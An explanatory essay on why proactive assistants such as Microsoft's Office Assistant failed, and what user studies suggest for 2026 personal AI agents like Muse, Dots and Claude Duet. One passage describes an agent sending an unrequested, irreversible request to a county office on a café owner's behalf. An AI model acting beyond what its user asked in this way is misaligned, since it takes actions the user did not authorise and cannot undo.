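# What failed proactive software assistants teach about deploying AI agents

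## What a proactive assistant is and where the idea came from

A proactive assistant is software that offers help or takes action that the user didn't specifically request. Software companies and research laboratories built several in the 1990s and 2000s. Users rejected the best-known one, Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paper clip that most people remember as Clippy.

In 2026 the idea is back as personal agents. These programs run on large language models and work continuously for one person, with access to that person's email, calendar and other accounts. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each offer one. Comparisons with the paper clip began early. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a feature that starts conversations, Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) included the warning that "Clippy got a bad rap for a reason." Anyone who deploys such an agent has to decide when it should speak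 up, what it may do alone, and how to tell when people have had enough of it. The makers of the older assistants faced most of the same decisions and left a record of how theirs turned out. It is less clear how much of that record still applies, because the new systems understand and can do far more than the old ones.

### The terms

A proactive assistant helps without being asked. For example, a phone is proactive if it tells its owner to leave early for the airport because of a traffic jam the owner never asked about. A search engine is reactive because it helps only when asked, and so is an ordinary chatbot, which answers a question and then waits for the next one.

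*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity in current systems as anticipatory behavior meant to address a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request." That condition is harder to apply when the user has given a standing instruction. *ChatGPT Dots* (Hoeijmakers, 2026), an account of a first few days with OpenAI's agent, identifies the novelty as giving software an ongoing responsibility, such as watching for unpaid invoices, rather than the single assignments a chatbot gets. Suppose that three weeks later the agent sends a message that a certain client is late again and a reminder is ready to send. The user asked it to watch for unpaid invoices, but the software judged that this invoice deserved a message that day, and that judgment can be wrong. The message therefore counts as proactive, which is why the definition includes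 the words "that particular help." An alarm clock does not count, because its owner fixed the time and left it nothing to judge.

In the 1990s, an interface agent was a program that monitored how a person used software and then helped or acted for them. For example, a mail program might detect that its user always puts the school newsletter in one folder and start filing it there automatically. In the rival approach, direct manipulation, the user acts on visible objects and immediately sees results that can be reversed. Someone who drags a photo into a folder, for instance, can drag it back out. Pattie Maes of MIT and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland publicly debated the two approaches in 1997.

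Mixed-initiative interaction lies between them, since either the person or the system may take the next step. For example, a driver picks the destination, the navigation app suggests a faster route halfway there, and the driver takes it or ignores it. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was working toward this by 1999, when he published *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, subtitled "In Pursuit of Mixed-Initiative Computing."

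An LLM agent is a system built on a large language model that plans and carries out steps with tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. It doesn't have to be proactive. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes an agent that can use its own computer to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. It describes the agent as "proactively choosing" among its skills, but the user asks for the breakfast and the agent decides only how to carry out the request. By the definition above, it is a reactive assistant with a lot of freedom.

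### Offering information, offering to act, and acting

Assistants that start things themselves differ in how much they do on their own. Some offer information. ChatGPT Pulse, the feature that prompted the Clippy comparison, does research unasked and presents updates based on the user's chats, feedback and connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025). Other assistants offer to act. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. An assistant can also act first and report afterwards.

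A proactive assistant can give information, offer to act, and act without being asked, all in one conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* shows the company's agent helping a café owner who is about to open a new location in Chicago. Duet reports that the espresso machine's installation has slipped to November 10. It has also filled in the county's health permit form, and it asks the owner to approve a $640 fee. After the payment, it mentions that it has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7, though the conversation doesn't show the owner requesting one. The message to the county is harmless and probably welcome, but it went to a government office on the owner's behalf and can't be unsent.

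Mistakes become more serious along this scale. The user only has to glance at unwanted information, but also has to make a decision about an unwanted offer. After an unwanted action, someone has to notice it, work out what happened and reverse it, if that is still possible. The Office Assistant mostly gave tips and offered help, so the long record of complaints about it concerns the less serious kinds of error. The older evidence on unrequested action comes mainly from research prototypes with few users.

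Oh and colleagues divide proactive behavior slightly differently, into preparing, suggesting and executing. Preparing means gathering or organizing material without presenting it or changing anything. This is a useful addition because prepared work doesn't require the user's attention until they see it. They also point out that the right level of proactivity varies by task for the same person. A developer may let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing every change to the application itself.

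### The problem the first assistants addressed

The early assistants were a response to software such as word processors and spreadsheets, which gained commands faster than people could learn them. Direct manipulation works well when everything a program can do fits on the screen. Once there are hundreds of commands, most end up in nested menus and dialog boxes, and a user who needs one must know that it exists, what it is called and where to find it. Manuals and help indexes did not solve this, because looking something up requires a name for it. A person who doesn't know that a program can number the headings of a long report will number them by hand rather than search for the command. In principle, software that watched people work could suggest a command when it became useful. The MIT researchers also wanted to help with the growing volume of mail, meetings and news that people handled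 in much the same way every day.

Chat interfaces solved part of this. Users can describe what they want in their own words instead of finding a command, but they still have to know what to ask for. Fidji Simo's *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* says of OpenAI's own chat product that people must give specific instructions and understand what the AI can do. The investor M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Profoundly Proactive*, adds that people who can ask for anything may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing. Simo had a product to promote, Siegler is openly enthusiastic about the new agents, and neither offers measurements. Their complaint is still plausible, because even a badly organized menu shows users what is available and an empty text box doesn't. The original reason for building proactive assistants therefore still applies to chat interfaces, and may be stronger there.

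### From the MIT agents to Muse, Dots and Duet

| Date | System | What it did without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Interface agents from Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab | Learned how a person handled mail, meetings and news, then suggested the next step or took it |
| 1995 | Microsoft Bob | Guided home users through a cartoon house of programs, with animated characters giving advice |
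| 1997–2007 | Office Assistant | Offered tips and help with the document on screen |
| 1998–1999 | Lumière and LookOut, Microsoft Research prototypes | Estimated what a user needed; LookOut offered to turn email into calendar appointments |
| 2003–2008 | CALO, a research project led by SRI International with US defense funding | Helped office workers with tasks, meetings and email, and learned from them |
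| 2011–2014 | Siri, Google Now, Alexa | Mostly answered requests, though Google Now also showed traffic and travel information unasked |
| 2025 | ChatGPT Pulse | Presented personalized research updates |
| 2026 | Muse, Dots, Claude Duet | Offer information, offer to act, and act |

The entries are more closely related than their dates suggest. The Office Assistant's characters came from the thinking behind Bob, and Lumière, a project on inferring software users' goals and needs, fed into the same product. Horvitz records that Microsoft was confident enough in LookOut to put it in a television commercial in the summer of 1998. Siri began as a company spun out of SRI while CALO was running. Oh and colleagues base their definition of proactivity for the agents of 2026 partly on a 2007 paper by Karen Myers and Neil Yorke-Smith, who worked on CALO.

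The phone assistants mostly took less initiative than earlier ones, waiting for a button press or a wake word. Siegler sees the return of initiative as the main difference from "the Alexa and Siri of old," and gives much of the credit for starting the current wave to Instinct, a startup whose agent messaged new users from the beginning to tell them what it could do.

The large companies followed within a few weeks of one another. Meta announced Muse on September 8, 2026, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and long-running than typical chatbots. People talk to Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp, and each person's agent runs on a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that also holds that person's data. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* followed on September 29 and presented Dots as "always-on agents built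 to handle everything." Hoeijmakers explains that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, a memory that develops with use, and access to whatever applications its owner connects. Claude Duet is the most limited release of the three. Anthropic's *Release notes* date its research preview to October 21, for subscribers to two paid plans. Anthropic offers it only in the United States and keeps a waitlist.

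Meta (2026) says that Muse can, unprompted, turn a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and keep working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. OpenAI says a dot will catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. Anthropic says Duet sends a briefing every morning, drafts next steps, and then stays quiet until something needs the user's attention. These are the companies' own accounts of how their products should behave, and they include no figures on how often users want the unprompted suggestions.

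Hoeijmakers read OpenAI's announcement several times and "struggled to understand what was genuinely new," since much of the technology already existed in pieces. Hoeijmakers eventually suspected that the value lay more in persistence and initiative than in intelligence.

### When an old lesson carries over

A lesson from an old assistant applies to a new system only if the new system still has the cause of the old failure. If people switched off the Office Assistant because it misjudged what they were writing, the lesson doesn't apply to a system that reads the document properly. But if they switched it off because any unrequested message breaks concentration, however apt it is, better reading won't fix the problem. The fact that Clippy annoyed people is consistent with both explanations. We therefore need to know why people switched it off, which is hard to establish because they were reacting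 to unrequested offers, the quality of the advice and a cartoon face all at once.

The test also cannot reveal failures that were impossible for the old systems, because it only sorts failures that happened. For example, a program without access to email could not send a wrong one. Each difference between the generations therefore needs to be checked for the causes of failure it adds as well as those it removes.

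The difference people usually mention first is that language models understand language better than the Office Assistant did. The Office Assistant worked from clues such as the user's recent actions and a few words on the page, while a language model can follow the whole text. That should reduce offers of help with the wrong task, but it is much less useful for judging whether the person wants help at that moment, which the document may not show at all.

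Access to accounts gives an assistant even more evidence about what someone needs. The Office Assistant saw only what happened inside Office, while Muse can connect a saved video, a dinner invitation and a friend's dietary restrictions. The Office Assistant annoyed people even though it knew little about them, and an assistant that knows more can also put people off. Siegler, who thinks that Muse and Dots strike the balance well, warns that suggestions can seem "creepy" when they draw on what the service knows about a person. Axios reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's persistent memory had already led some users to call it intrusive.

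An assistant that can file a refund request is more useful than one that only mentions that refunds exist, but its mistakes can also affect banks, shops and colleagues. Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email or making a purchase. These checks bring back the interruptions that people disliked in the 1990s, and a wrong click can now send an email or make a purchase the user didn't want.

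Working while the user is away is probably the largest departure from the older designs. The Office Assistant could help only with what the user was doing at the time. Oh and colleagues separate "interaction time," when the person is active, from "sleep time," when the agent can work without competing for attention or computing power. In their study of 30 participants, people often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent scheduled the work for sleep time, even if the result needed correcting. The evidence is modest because participants judged scenarios rather than living with an agent for months, but it suggests that one likely cause of the old failure is avoidable. However, nobody is watching while the agent works. Direct manipulation let people catch errors because they saw each result immediately. With an agent that works overnight, people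 have to check either beforehand, by approving a request, or afterwards, by reading a log such as the audit trail that Muse keeps of what it has done and plans to do.

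## How the Office Assistant was built, shipped and withdrawn

### What Office took from Bob

The Office Assistant was Microsoft's second attempt at a cartoon helper for adults. The first was Microsoft Bob, a set of programs presented as a cartoon house, which went on sale in March 1995. People clicked on a pad of paper to write a letter or on a checkbook to manage their money. Tandy Trower, who founded Microsoft's user interface design group, reviewed the project at Bill Gates's request. Trower (2010) recalls in *Bob and Beyond* that Bob's program manager, Karen Fries, compared software to a restaurant. She thought people facing hundreds of commands should have a helper, like the waiter who helps diners choose from a vast menu.

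Bob sold about 58,000 copies, and Microsoft dropped it after a year. Trower gives two main reasons. Many adults found the house childish or condescending, and even those who found it useful didn't want to admit they needed it. Bob was also only a thin layer over Windows, so the guidance stopped whenever someone needed a function that Bob didn't include, and not everyone could find the way back. A reader of Trower's article added that Bob's assistant would offer to change the password after three wrong attempts in a row, which made the password useless.

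In Hardcore Software's "Clippy, The F*cking Clown", Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office 97, writes that Gates called any animated helper "the clown". When the Office team presented its plan, Gates acted out a user who clicked "next" so many times that he just wanted the clown out of the way. The team believed it had learned from Bob that people wouldn't accept a complete cartoon environment, and that Office couldn't route every command through a character's step-by-step questions. So it kept the ordinary menus and toolbars and put the character beside them.

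That dealt with one of Trower's complaints, since users no longer had to leave the helper's world to reach the real program. But the helper was still condescending, because it was still a cartoon and was now going to people at work, many of whom had used these programs for years. The team also reused Bob's code, which confined the character to its own small window. Trower notes that this made it hard to have the character point at the menu entry it was describing.

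### The three parts of the design

Sinofsky's team had noticed that office workers mostly got help by asking whichever colleague knew the software best. Customers also wrote in to ask for features Office already had. The team set out to make Office provide the same kind of help as that colleague.

People could type questions in their own words, because a good colleague can answer a vaguely worded question. Someone who asked how to print sideways would get help with landscape pages. The technology had already shipped in Office 95 as the Answer Wizard, and by Sinofsky's account it was working well. In an earlier Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, Sinofsky remembers helping a woman who wanted to send Christmas cards to all her contacts. The Assistant directed her to "mail merge," a name few people would guess.

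The Assistant also kept track of recent actions to detect where someone had gone wrong, as a colleague looking over their shoulder might. If a person clicked Print, then Cancel, then Print again, it could offer help with printing.

The remaining part was the animated character, which delivered the program's routine messages as well as the help. The paper clip now asked whether to save a file and announced that the spelling check was complete. In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky calls this the biggest and riskiest bet of the feature. Earlier kinds of help had been separate tools that people could overlook, and the team wanted this one to be part of ordinary work. The drawback was that people saw the character many times a day when they didn't need help.

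Microsoft launched Office 97 on January 16, 1997, when Office applications had 55 million users (Microsoft, 1997). The launch announcement described the Assistant as a help system that "interactively provides suggestions."

### What the prototype had and the product lacked

The help based on recent actions came from Lumière, the Microsoft Research project that Horvitz worked on. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an Excel prototype and what became of it in Office 97. The prototype covered roughly 40 problems that Excel users have, while the Office Assistant covered up to thousands of possible goals in each application but had much less information about the user and what they had been doing.

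Lumière kept a lasting profile of the tasks each user had completed and the help topics they had read. It used this profile to estimate competence, so someone who had often made charts would be rated as needing less help with them than a beginner. The Office Assistant had no such profile and did not account for competence, so a legal secretary and a twelve-year-old who did the same things on screen would get the same suggestions.

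The prototype also combined events over time. In one example, a user searched through several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and then paused. Each action means little alone, but together they suggest that the user wants to do something to the whole sheet and can't find the command. The product used only the most recent actions from a small set of simple ones, and it ignored even those when the user typed a question. If someone who had been struggling with a chart typed "how do I change the color", the product would base its answer on those words alone.

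Finally, Office 97 left out Lumière's rule for offering help and the window that the rule controlled. Lumière estimated how likely the user was to want help at that moment, and opened a small window only when the estimate passed a threshold that the user could adjust. The window didn't take over the keyboard. If the user ignored it, it closed after a short apology, and the same advice didn't come back until the system's best guess had changed. In Office 97, Horvitz and colleagues write, the product's inferences "are available only when the user requests assistance explicitly."

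### Where the pop-ups came from

That statement is surprising, because people remember the paper clip for appearing uninvited. Horvitz explains the discrepancy on the web page *Lumiere Project*. The Office team added a fairly simple set of rules on top of the researchers' system, and those rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz's group heard about the plan and worried that the tips would distract people.

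Other records support this account. Microsoft's *GuessHelp Property*, a reference page for programmers, says the Assistant showed its guesses about what the user needed when the user clicked it or pressed F1. Sinofsky's earlier blog post also describes the user clicking first. Trower adds that the Office team worked out for itself which tasks the character would offer to help with. Sinofsky's later memoir describes the plan as offering suggestions "either proactively or on request," so the team may have intended to provide more unprompted help than it shipped.

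*WD97*, a Microsoft support article about turning off tips in Word, gives five examples of what could trigger one. Four concerned formatting. If someone numbered a list by hand, started a line with a dash, typed dashes under a heading or drew the edge of a table with plus signs and hyphens, the Assistant might point out that Word could do it automatically. In the famous fifth example, someone typed "Dear Mom," and pressed Enter, and the Assistant said, "It looks like you're writing a letter. Would you like help?" *Word 97*, a guide to the program, gives the exact pattern as "Dear" or "To" followed by a name, then a colon or comma, then Enter.

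This rule usually identified the task correctly, since someone who types "Dear Thomas," on a line of its own is almost certainly writing a letter. But it did not account for whether that person wanted help, and most adults who start a letter know how to continue.

The help was also more elaborate than most letters needed. Anyone who accepted it got the Letter Wizard, which O'Reilly's *Tools Letter Wizard* describes, in its Word 2000 version, as a dialog box with four tabs. It covered page designs, reference lines, space for a printed letterhead, carbon-copy recipients and the choice of closing. The O'Reilly entry describes starting from a template as generally easier. Sinofsky calls the wizard "incredibly complicated" and recalls that most of its options went unused. The team had thought the prompt acceptable because Word already advertised the feature in a yellow bar at the top of the screen,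 but the prompt used much the same trigger for a far more noticeable interruption.

The prompt was worst for people who wrote many letters. In *Letter wizard*, a forum post, a user who liked the Assistant's help with unfamiliar tasks complained that it appeared with every letter and that there seemed to be no way to dismiss it from the keyboard. People could turn the prompt off, but the setting that Microsoft's support article recommends also turned off all other tips about using features more effectively, so this user would have lost the useful tips too.

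Office 97 already had a less intrusive way of giving tips. Another of Microsoft's *WD97* support articles, on resetting tips, explains that a yellow light bulb appeared in the Assistant's window when a tip was available. The user could click on it or carry on working, and each tip appeared only once. If the letter prompt had worked the same way, regular letter writers would have seen the light bulb for it only once.

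Some of the other intrusions had nothing to do with advice. Trower recalls that the first time people ran Office, the character blocked the program until they acknowledged it. Most of the characters did a little dance when someone saved a file. The Assistant's window was always visible by default, and Microsoft conceded in a support article that people with small or crowded screens might find it "too obtrusive." They could hide it, but O'Reilly's *Help → Microsoft Word Help* warned Word 2000 users that a hidden Assistant would reappear when it had a message for them.

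### How Microsoft withdrew it

Microsoft improved the Assistant in Office 2000, then withdrew it in two stages. On April 11, 2001, Microsoft (2001) announced that the next version, Office XP, would ship on May 31 with the Assistant turned off by default. The press release joked that the paper clip was trying to get its old job back. As MSDN (2011), a magazine column for programmers, later pointed out, the publicized change only affected the initial state of one checkbox, and the Assistant remained in the product for another six years.

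The second stage of the withdrawal came with Office 2007. Jensen Harris, who worked on its new interface, wrote in Microsoft's *New Rectangles to the Rescue?* that the team had to remove the Assistant "for good this time," with no option to turn it back on. By then the removal was hardly controversial. As a student, Harris had liked the characters, mostly as something to show friends, but had switched them off when there were papers to write.

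Sinofsky reports that years later Microsoft was still getting letters from people who loved the character. Kennedy (2004), in *clippy and user experience*, quotes Chris Pratley, a program manager at Microsoft, who estimated that about half of users liked it. Pratley thought this wasn't good enough when a large part of the other half "felt strongly negative." If his estimate is roughly right, the common story that everybody hated the Assistant is wrong. But a product that ships to tens of millions of people can't easily survive that kind of split, because the people who dislike it have to put up with it or work out how to turn it off.

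### Three explanations from people involved

Sinofsky, Horvitz and Microsoft (in its announcement) explain the failure differently. Each had a reason to prefer their own explanation, so it helps to ask what else would be true if that explanation were right.

In Hardcore Software, Sinofsky argues that the artificial intelligence of the time wasn't good enough, because Office had too many commands and possible next steps for the software to guess well. If so, the guesses should have disappointed people even when they asked for them by clicking on the character, and a much better system might make the idea work. Sinofsky also says that "the mistake" was to offer help with something as simple and obvious as starting a letter. In that case, dropping that one rule should have removed much of the anger.

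Sinofsky gives these explanations together, but they are separate. The letter prompt followed a fixed rule and involved no guessing about recent actions, so weak inference can't explain it. It became the part that everyone remembers. In MSDN's favorite parody, from US public radio, the paper clip offers to help dig a grave and asks whether it is a business grave or a personal one. But jokes tend to copy the most quotable line, so they don't show that the letter prompt caused most of the damage. The routine messages, animations and other tips continued even when users weren't writing letters.

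Horvitz thinks Office used too little of the research, which is nearly the opposite of Sinofsky's first explanation. The Office team replaced the researchers' timing method, reportedly because it was too cautious and showed the character too rarely. Sinofsky remembers reading this criticism of Office in The Economist a few years after the launch and being hurt by it, since the product "was as much their work as our work." If Horvitz is right, a version with the missing parts should have annoyed people less. A profile could have taken into account that someone wrote five letters a day, and a window that closed by itself would have interrupted that person very little.

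This is plausible, but Office 97 didn't test it. In the researchers' own early experiments, human experts who watched people's screens from another room were typically unsure what those people were trying to do, and their bad advice led some users astray. A more faithful version of Lumière would still have made wrong offers, though it would probably have made fewer of them, and less obtrusively.

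Microsoft's explanation in 2001, given by product manager Lisa Gurry, was that Office XP was "so easy to use that Clippy is no longer necessary, or useful." Gurry credited new features such as task panes, which are panels of commands beside the document. If this explanation is right, people needed less help, and annoyance was not the main problem. We would then expect even people who liked the Assistant to stop using it.

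Good evidence contradicts this. Harris later wrote that task panes "just added complexity to the product," because they gave people one more place to search besides the old menus and toolbars. Harris also says users weren't finding features they had asked Microsoft to add, the problem the Assistant was meant to solve. Pratley says Microsoft changed the default because people strongly disliked the Assistant. The 2001 announcement was part of a campaign to sell upgrades, and telling customers the new version was easier served that purpose better than telling them many had hated the old one.

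We can therefore set aside the official explanation, and we can be fairly confident that simple rules, rather than the Bayesian inferences, produced the best-known pop-ups. We can't tell from the record whether the technology was fundamentally weak or Microsoft used good technology badly, since either could produce an assistant that interrupts people with unwanted advice. Trower puts much of the blame on the characters' behavior, which neither Sinofsky's argument about technology nor Horvitz's about timing addresses.

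Pratley also said that the Assistant was optimized for first-time use, according to *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a blog post from SIGCIS, a group of computing historians. This fits the documents well. A new user learns from the first letter prompt that Word has a letter-writing feature, but learns nothing from the fiftieth, which interrupts just as much. This would also explain how the same feature could be popular with beginners and hated by people who used Office every day.

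### Unrequested help that lasted

Other unrequested help from the same period as the Office Assistant is still in use, so the Assistant's failure doesn't show that people want software to help only when they ask. In Office 97, according to Microsoft's launch announcement, Word checked grammar as people typed, and Excel automatically fixed common mistakes in formulas. Word processors and phones still underline misspelled words and correct them automatically, and many email programs now suggest short replies.

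| Help | Size | Cost of ignoring it | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling underline | Marks one word | A glance at most | Nothing to undo, because the text stays the same |
| Autocorrect | Changes one word | None when it is right; when it is wrong, the writer has to notice | Undo, or retype the word |
| Suggested reply | Offers a few words | None; the person writes their own reply | Edit or delete the text before sending |
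| Office Assistant's letter prompt | Offers a wizard for a whole letter | An animated interruption and often a reach for the mouse | Cancel the wizard, then face the same prompt with the next letter |

The SIGCIS post compares the Office Assistant with spelling underlines. A red underline doesn't interrupt writers, who can deal with it whenever they like and will still see it when looking over the document. This makes many false alarms tolerable. A family history may contain hundreds of surnames that aren't in the dictionary, and the writer can ignore the red lines under all of them. The writer can also add a name to the dictionary, which stops the underlining of that name without affecting the rest of the spelling check, and the forum user with too many letters needed this kind of control.

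Autocorrect has outlasted the paper clip, even though it acts without asking and the paper clip only offered help. This suggests that people don't object mainly to software taking the initiative. Autocorrect has probably lasted because each change is tiny, happens in front of the writer and takes a moment to reverse. However, a wrong correction can go unnoticed and end up in a message to someone's boss, a risk that an unwanted offer to help with a letter didn't carry.

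These features also differ from the Assistant in other ways, so we shouldn't credit their success only to size and reversibility. None of them has a face, and the needs they address are much easier to predict. Hardly anyone means to type "teh," while many people who type "Dear Thomas," want to write the letter without help. A spelling checker would also annoy people if most of the words it marked were correct.

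Small corrections also can't show people features they don't know exist, which the Office team wanted to do. An underline would not have led the woman with the Christmas cards to mail merge. That kind of help takes some explanation and a few minutes of attention, so an unwanted offer of it is more disruptive than a red line under a surname.

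## Finding the cause: the initiative, the advice or the character

The people who built the Office Assistant disagreed about why it annoyed users, and the users may not have known whether it was the unrequested offers, the advice or the cartoon face. Experiments can test each possible cause separately by changing one and keeping the others the same.

Complaints about the Assistant are also less reliable than they look. Luke Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip* (2003), a Stanford senior thesis, combined interviews with Word users and an experiment with different on-screen helpers. *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes Swartz's finding that even fairly experienced users blamed the Assistant for things such as automatic formatting. They might blame it, for example, when Word turned a dash into an unwanted bulleted list. Some of the hatred was therefore probably caused by other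 Word features. Beginners, whom the Assistant was supposed to help most, were at least somewhat confused about what it was for.

### Good advice that nobody asked for

*Be Quiet?* (Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, 2003) tested whether people dislike unrequested help even when it is good. No software of the time could give reliably good help, so a hidden person played the part of the software, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

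Forty-nine students at Georgia Tech made 25 marked changes to a document in an unfamiliar text editor. The editor had no menus or mouse support, so they needed key combinations they had just seen in a short video. One group could look these up in a printed manual. A second group could ask an assistant aloud, and a talking head in the corner of the screen answered in the form "To delete a character, press control-d." The third group had the same assistant, but it also made suggestions.

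The hidden experimenter followed strict rules about when to suggest something. If a participant moved the cursor to the start of a sentence one character at a time, the assistant mentioned the command that does it in one step. If a participant had just copied text, the assistant explained how to paste it. It never suggested a command the person had already used or asked about, and never made the same suggestion twice. The Office Assistant's letter prompt broke both of these last rules whenever a practiced letter writer typed "Dear."

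The suggestions didn't make people faster. The group that received them took 874 seconds on average, compared with 869 for the group that could only ask for help and 805 for the group with the manual, and the differences were not statistically significant. The three groups also remembered about the same number of commands afterwards. The group with suggestions received help 13.6 times on average, compared with 8.6 for the group that could only ask. The rules allowed only about five suggestions per person, so people who received suggestions apparently asked as many questions as those who could only ask.

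But 12 of the 15 participants who received suggestions reacted favorably, with comments such as "It answered questions before I had to ask." The two groups with an assistant rated it almost identically on whether it was intrusive, distracting and annoying, and on average both disagreed that it was any of these. Only four of the 18 participants in the request-only group reacted positively when the researchers asked whether they would want the assistant to make suggestions too.

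Xiao and colleagues suspect that memories of the paper clip were responsible. All the participants who had worked with an assistant knew the paper clip, and the word they used most often to describe it was "annoying." One said it was "like a stalker." This explanation is plausible, but people could also be bad at imagining help they haven't had, or inclined to praise whatever an experimenter has just given them. Whichever is right, asking people in a survey whether they would like a proactive assistant is a poor way to predict whether they will like the one they get.

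An earlier experiment tested Ted Selker's COACH (1994), which taught the programming language Lisp. COACH watched what learners typed, modeled what each of them knew, and used that model to decide when to offer advice and what to say. Xiao and colleagues report that learners who got the unrequested advice wrote five times as many functions as those who used COACH without it, had higher morale, and felt more comfortable with Lisp. They also describe a study in which an animated character called Herman the Bug gave students unrequested advice while they designed plants, and it improved both their learning and their motivation.

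So people don't reject software simply because it offers help unasked. However, everyone in these studies was learning something new, which is also when the Office Assistant seems to have been most welcome. None of the experiments spent a year following people who already knew the software and kept getting its suggestions.

### Wrong answers and irrelevant suggestions

The assistant in the 2003 experiment was better than any real one, so the same researchers next made it worse on purpose. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Agent Competence on User Performance*, Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone (2004) divided 51 students into five groups and gave them a similar editor with 30 commands. Every group had a talking assistant that answered questions and made suggestions. Participants rated the usefulness of each kind of help from 1 to 7. The researchers also counted the commands participants used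 to make the changes, since someone who knows the efficient commands needs fewer.

| Assistant | Usefulness of answers | Usefulness of suggestions | Commands used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 6.4 | 4.6 | 972 |
| Two in five answers wrong, but correct if the person asked again | 5.8 | 5.3 | 955 |
| Half the answers wrong, sometimes repeatedly | 4.6 | 5.1 | 867 |
| Half the suggestions irrelevant | 6.2 | 4.2 | 843 |
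| Competent, plus a help screen | 6.3 | 5.0 | 519 |

When half the answers were wrong, people rated them much less useful, and nearly all of them complained in the interviews. When half the suggestions were irrelevant, people rated them slightly but not significantly lower, and nobody in that group said the suggestions were unhelpful. One participant reasoned that even a human couldn't always guess what someone was trying to do. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people forgive bad suggestions more easily than bad answers because they don't expect every suggestion to be right.

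That may be true, but the numbers have other possible explanations. People rated even the competent assistant's suggestions at only 4.6, compared with 6.4 for its answers, so they may have forgiven the irrelevant ones because they didn't care much about any of them. Each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of a full point. The groups' experiences may also have differed less than the researchers intended. In three of the groups that received only suggestions the researchers considered relevant, nine of the 31 people still thought some were irrelevant, often because the advice came after they had already done the job the long way.

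The suggestions were also easy to ignore, because the assistant spoke them while people carried on typing. Four participants contrasted this with the paper clip, complaining that it used a dialog they had to attend to. One said it might cover a tool and then had to be dragged around the screen. A 50% error rate is much easier to put up with in a voice than in a window that blocks the work. Participants also finished in under half an hour on average, which isn't long enough to get sick of a few irrelevant suggestions.

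An experiment by Wendy Mackay (2001) suggests that the relevance of suggestions may matter less than designers assume, at least for learning. Mackay gave some users of a text editor relevant suggestions and others random ones, and both groups learned the same number of commands. Mackay advised designers to spend less effort on making the assistant clever and to let people switch the suggestions on and off. Xiao and colleagues note that some of the supposedly random suggestions may have been relevant by chance, which weakens the comparison.

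People in the group that got two wrong answers in five often blamed themselves for phrasing the question badly or speaking unclearly, rather than the assistant. They asked again, got the right answer, and rated the assistant nearly as highly as people with the competent one did. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a related problem in a newer experiment with a language model. Participants whose assistant asked them clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking its answers and were more likely to accept wrong ones unchanged. People can only mark an assistant down for errors they notice, so a company that relies on satisfaction scores may miss bad advice.

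The largest effect on performance in the 2004 study came from the help screen, a plain list of all 30 commands that people could open with one key. The group that had it used 519 commands on average, against 843 to 972 in the other groups. Of its ten members, three used only the assistant, three used only the screen, and four used both. One person felt "pretty dumb" talking to a computer, while another found speaking more natural than looking things up. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement to people being able to choose. The list itself may also explain it, because it shows people which commands exist. The three who relied on the assistant did about as well as the rest, which counts against that explanation, but three people are too few to settle the question. A help screen takes little work to provide, and it gives people who dislike the assistant another way to get the same help.

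### Whether the face was the problem

The case for putting characters in software drew on research by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves at Stanford. They and their colleagues found that people apply social rules to computers even though they know computers aren't people. Nass and Moon describe experiments in which people were polite to computers and returned favors to them. In another experiment, people thought a television set labeled as a specialist showed better programs than one labeled as a generalist.

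Designers who wanted friendlier software found this encouraging. *Computers as social actors*, a page on the group's work, explains how people used the research to answer the charge that building social skills into programs was frivolous. They argued that if users will treat a program socially whether or not anyone planned for it, designers may as well design for that properly. But this doesn't show that a program needs a face. The experiments suggest that people respond socially to quite ordinary machines, so adding a cartoon may gain little and may give people someone to be angry with. In a forum comment, DonHopkins goes further and calls Bob and the Office Assistant products of "a tragic misinterpretation" of the theory.

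In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass (2010) suggests that people hated the Assistant because it behaved in ways they would find unbearable in a colleague. The paper clip offered help with letters however many times someone had refused. It repeated unhelpful answers when people rephrased their questions, and it never learned anyone's name or preferences.

Microsoft asked Nass in 1998 to show that the paper clip character could be improved. Making it smarter would have taken too long, so Nass looked for a way unpopular people make friends and chose to give the character and the user a common enemy. In the new version, the paper clip asked whether its help had been useful. If the user clicked "no," it said this made it really angry, opened an email to Microsoft's support manager and urged the user to write a tougher complaint. Nass showed this to 25 people and reports that they loved it.

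The story is weak evidence that manners can change how people feel about a character whose advice is no better than before. Nass mentions no comparison group, and people saw something new and funny for only a short time. The joke also required an extra question after every piece of help, which by the hundredth time might have been as unwelcome as the offer to help with a letter.

If Nass is right that people hated the Assistant as they would hate a rude person, the same help should bother them less when it comes from something that doesn't look like a person. Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao (2002), in *Anthropomorphic Agents as a User Interface Paradigm*, compared three versions of a talking assistant with 39 students. One had an animated face that blinked and changed expression, another had the same face but moved only its mouth, and the third was a picture of a light bulb. The researchers found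 no significant differences between the versions in how friendly, intelligent, intrusive or annoying the students thought the assistant was.

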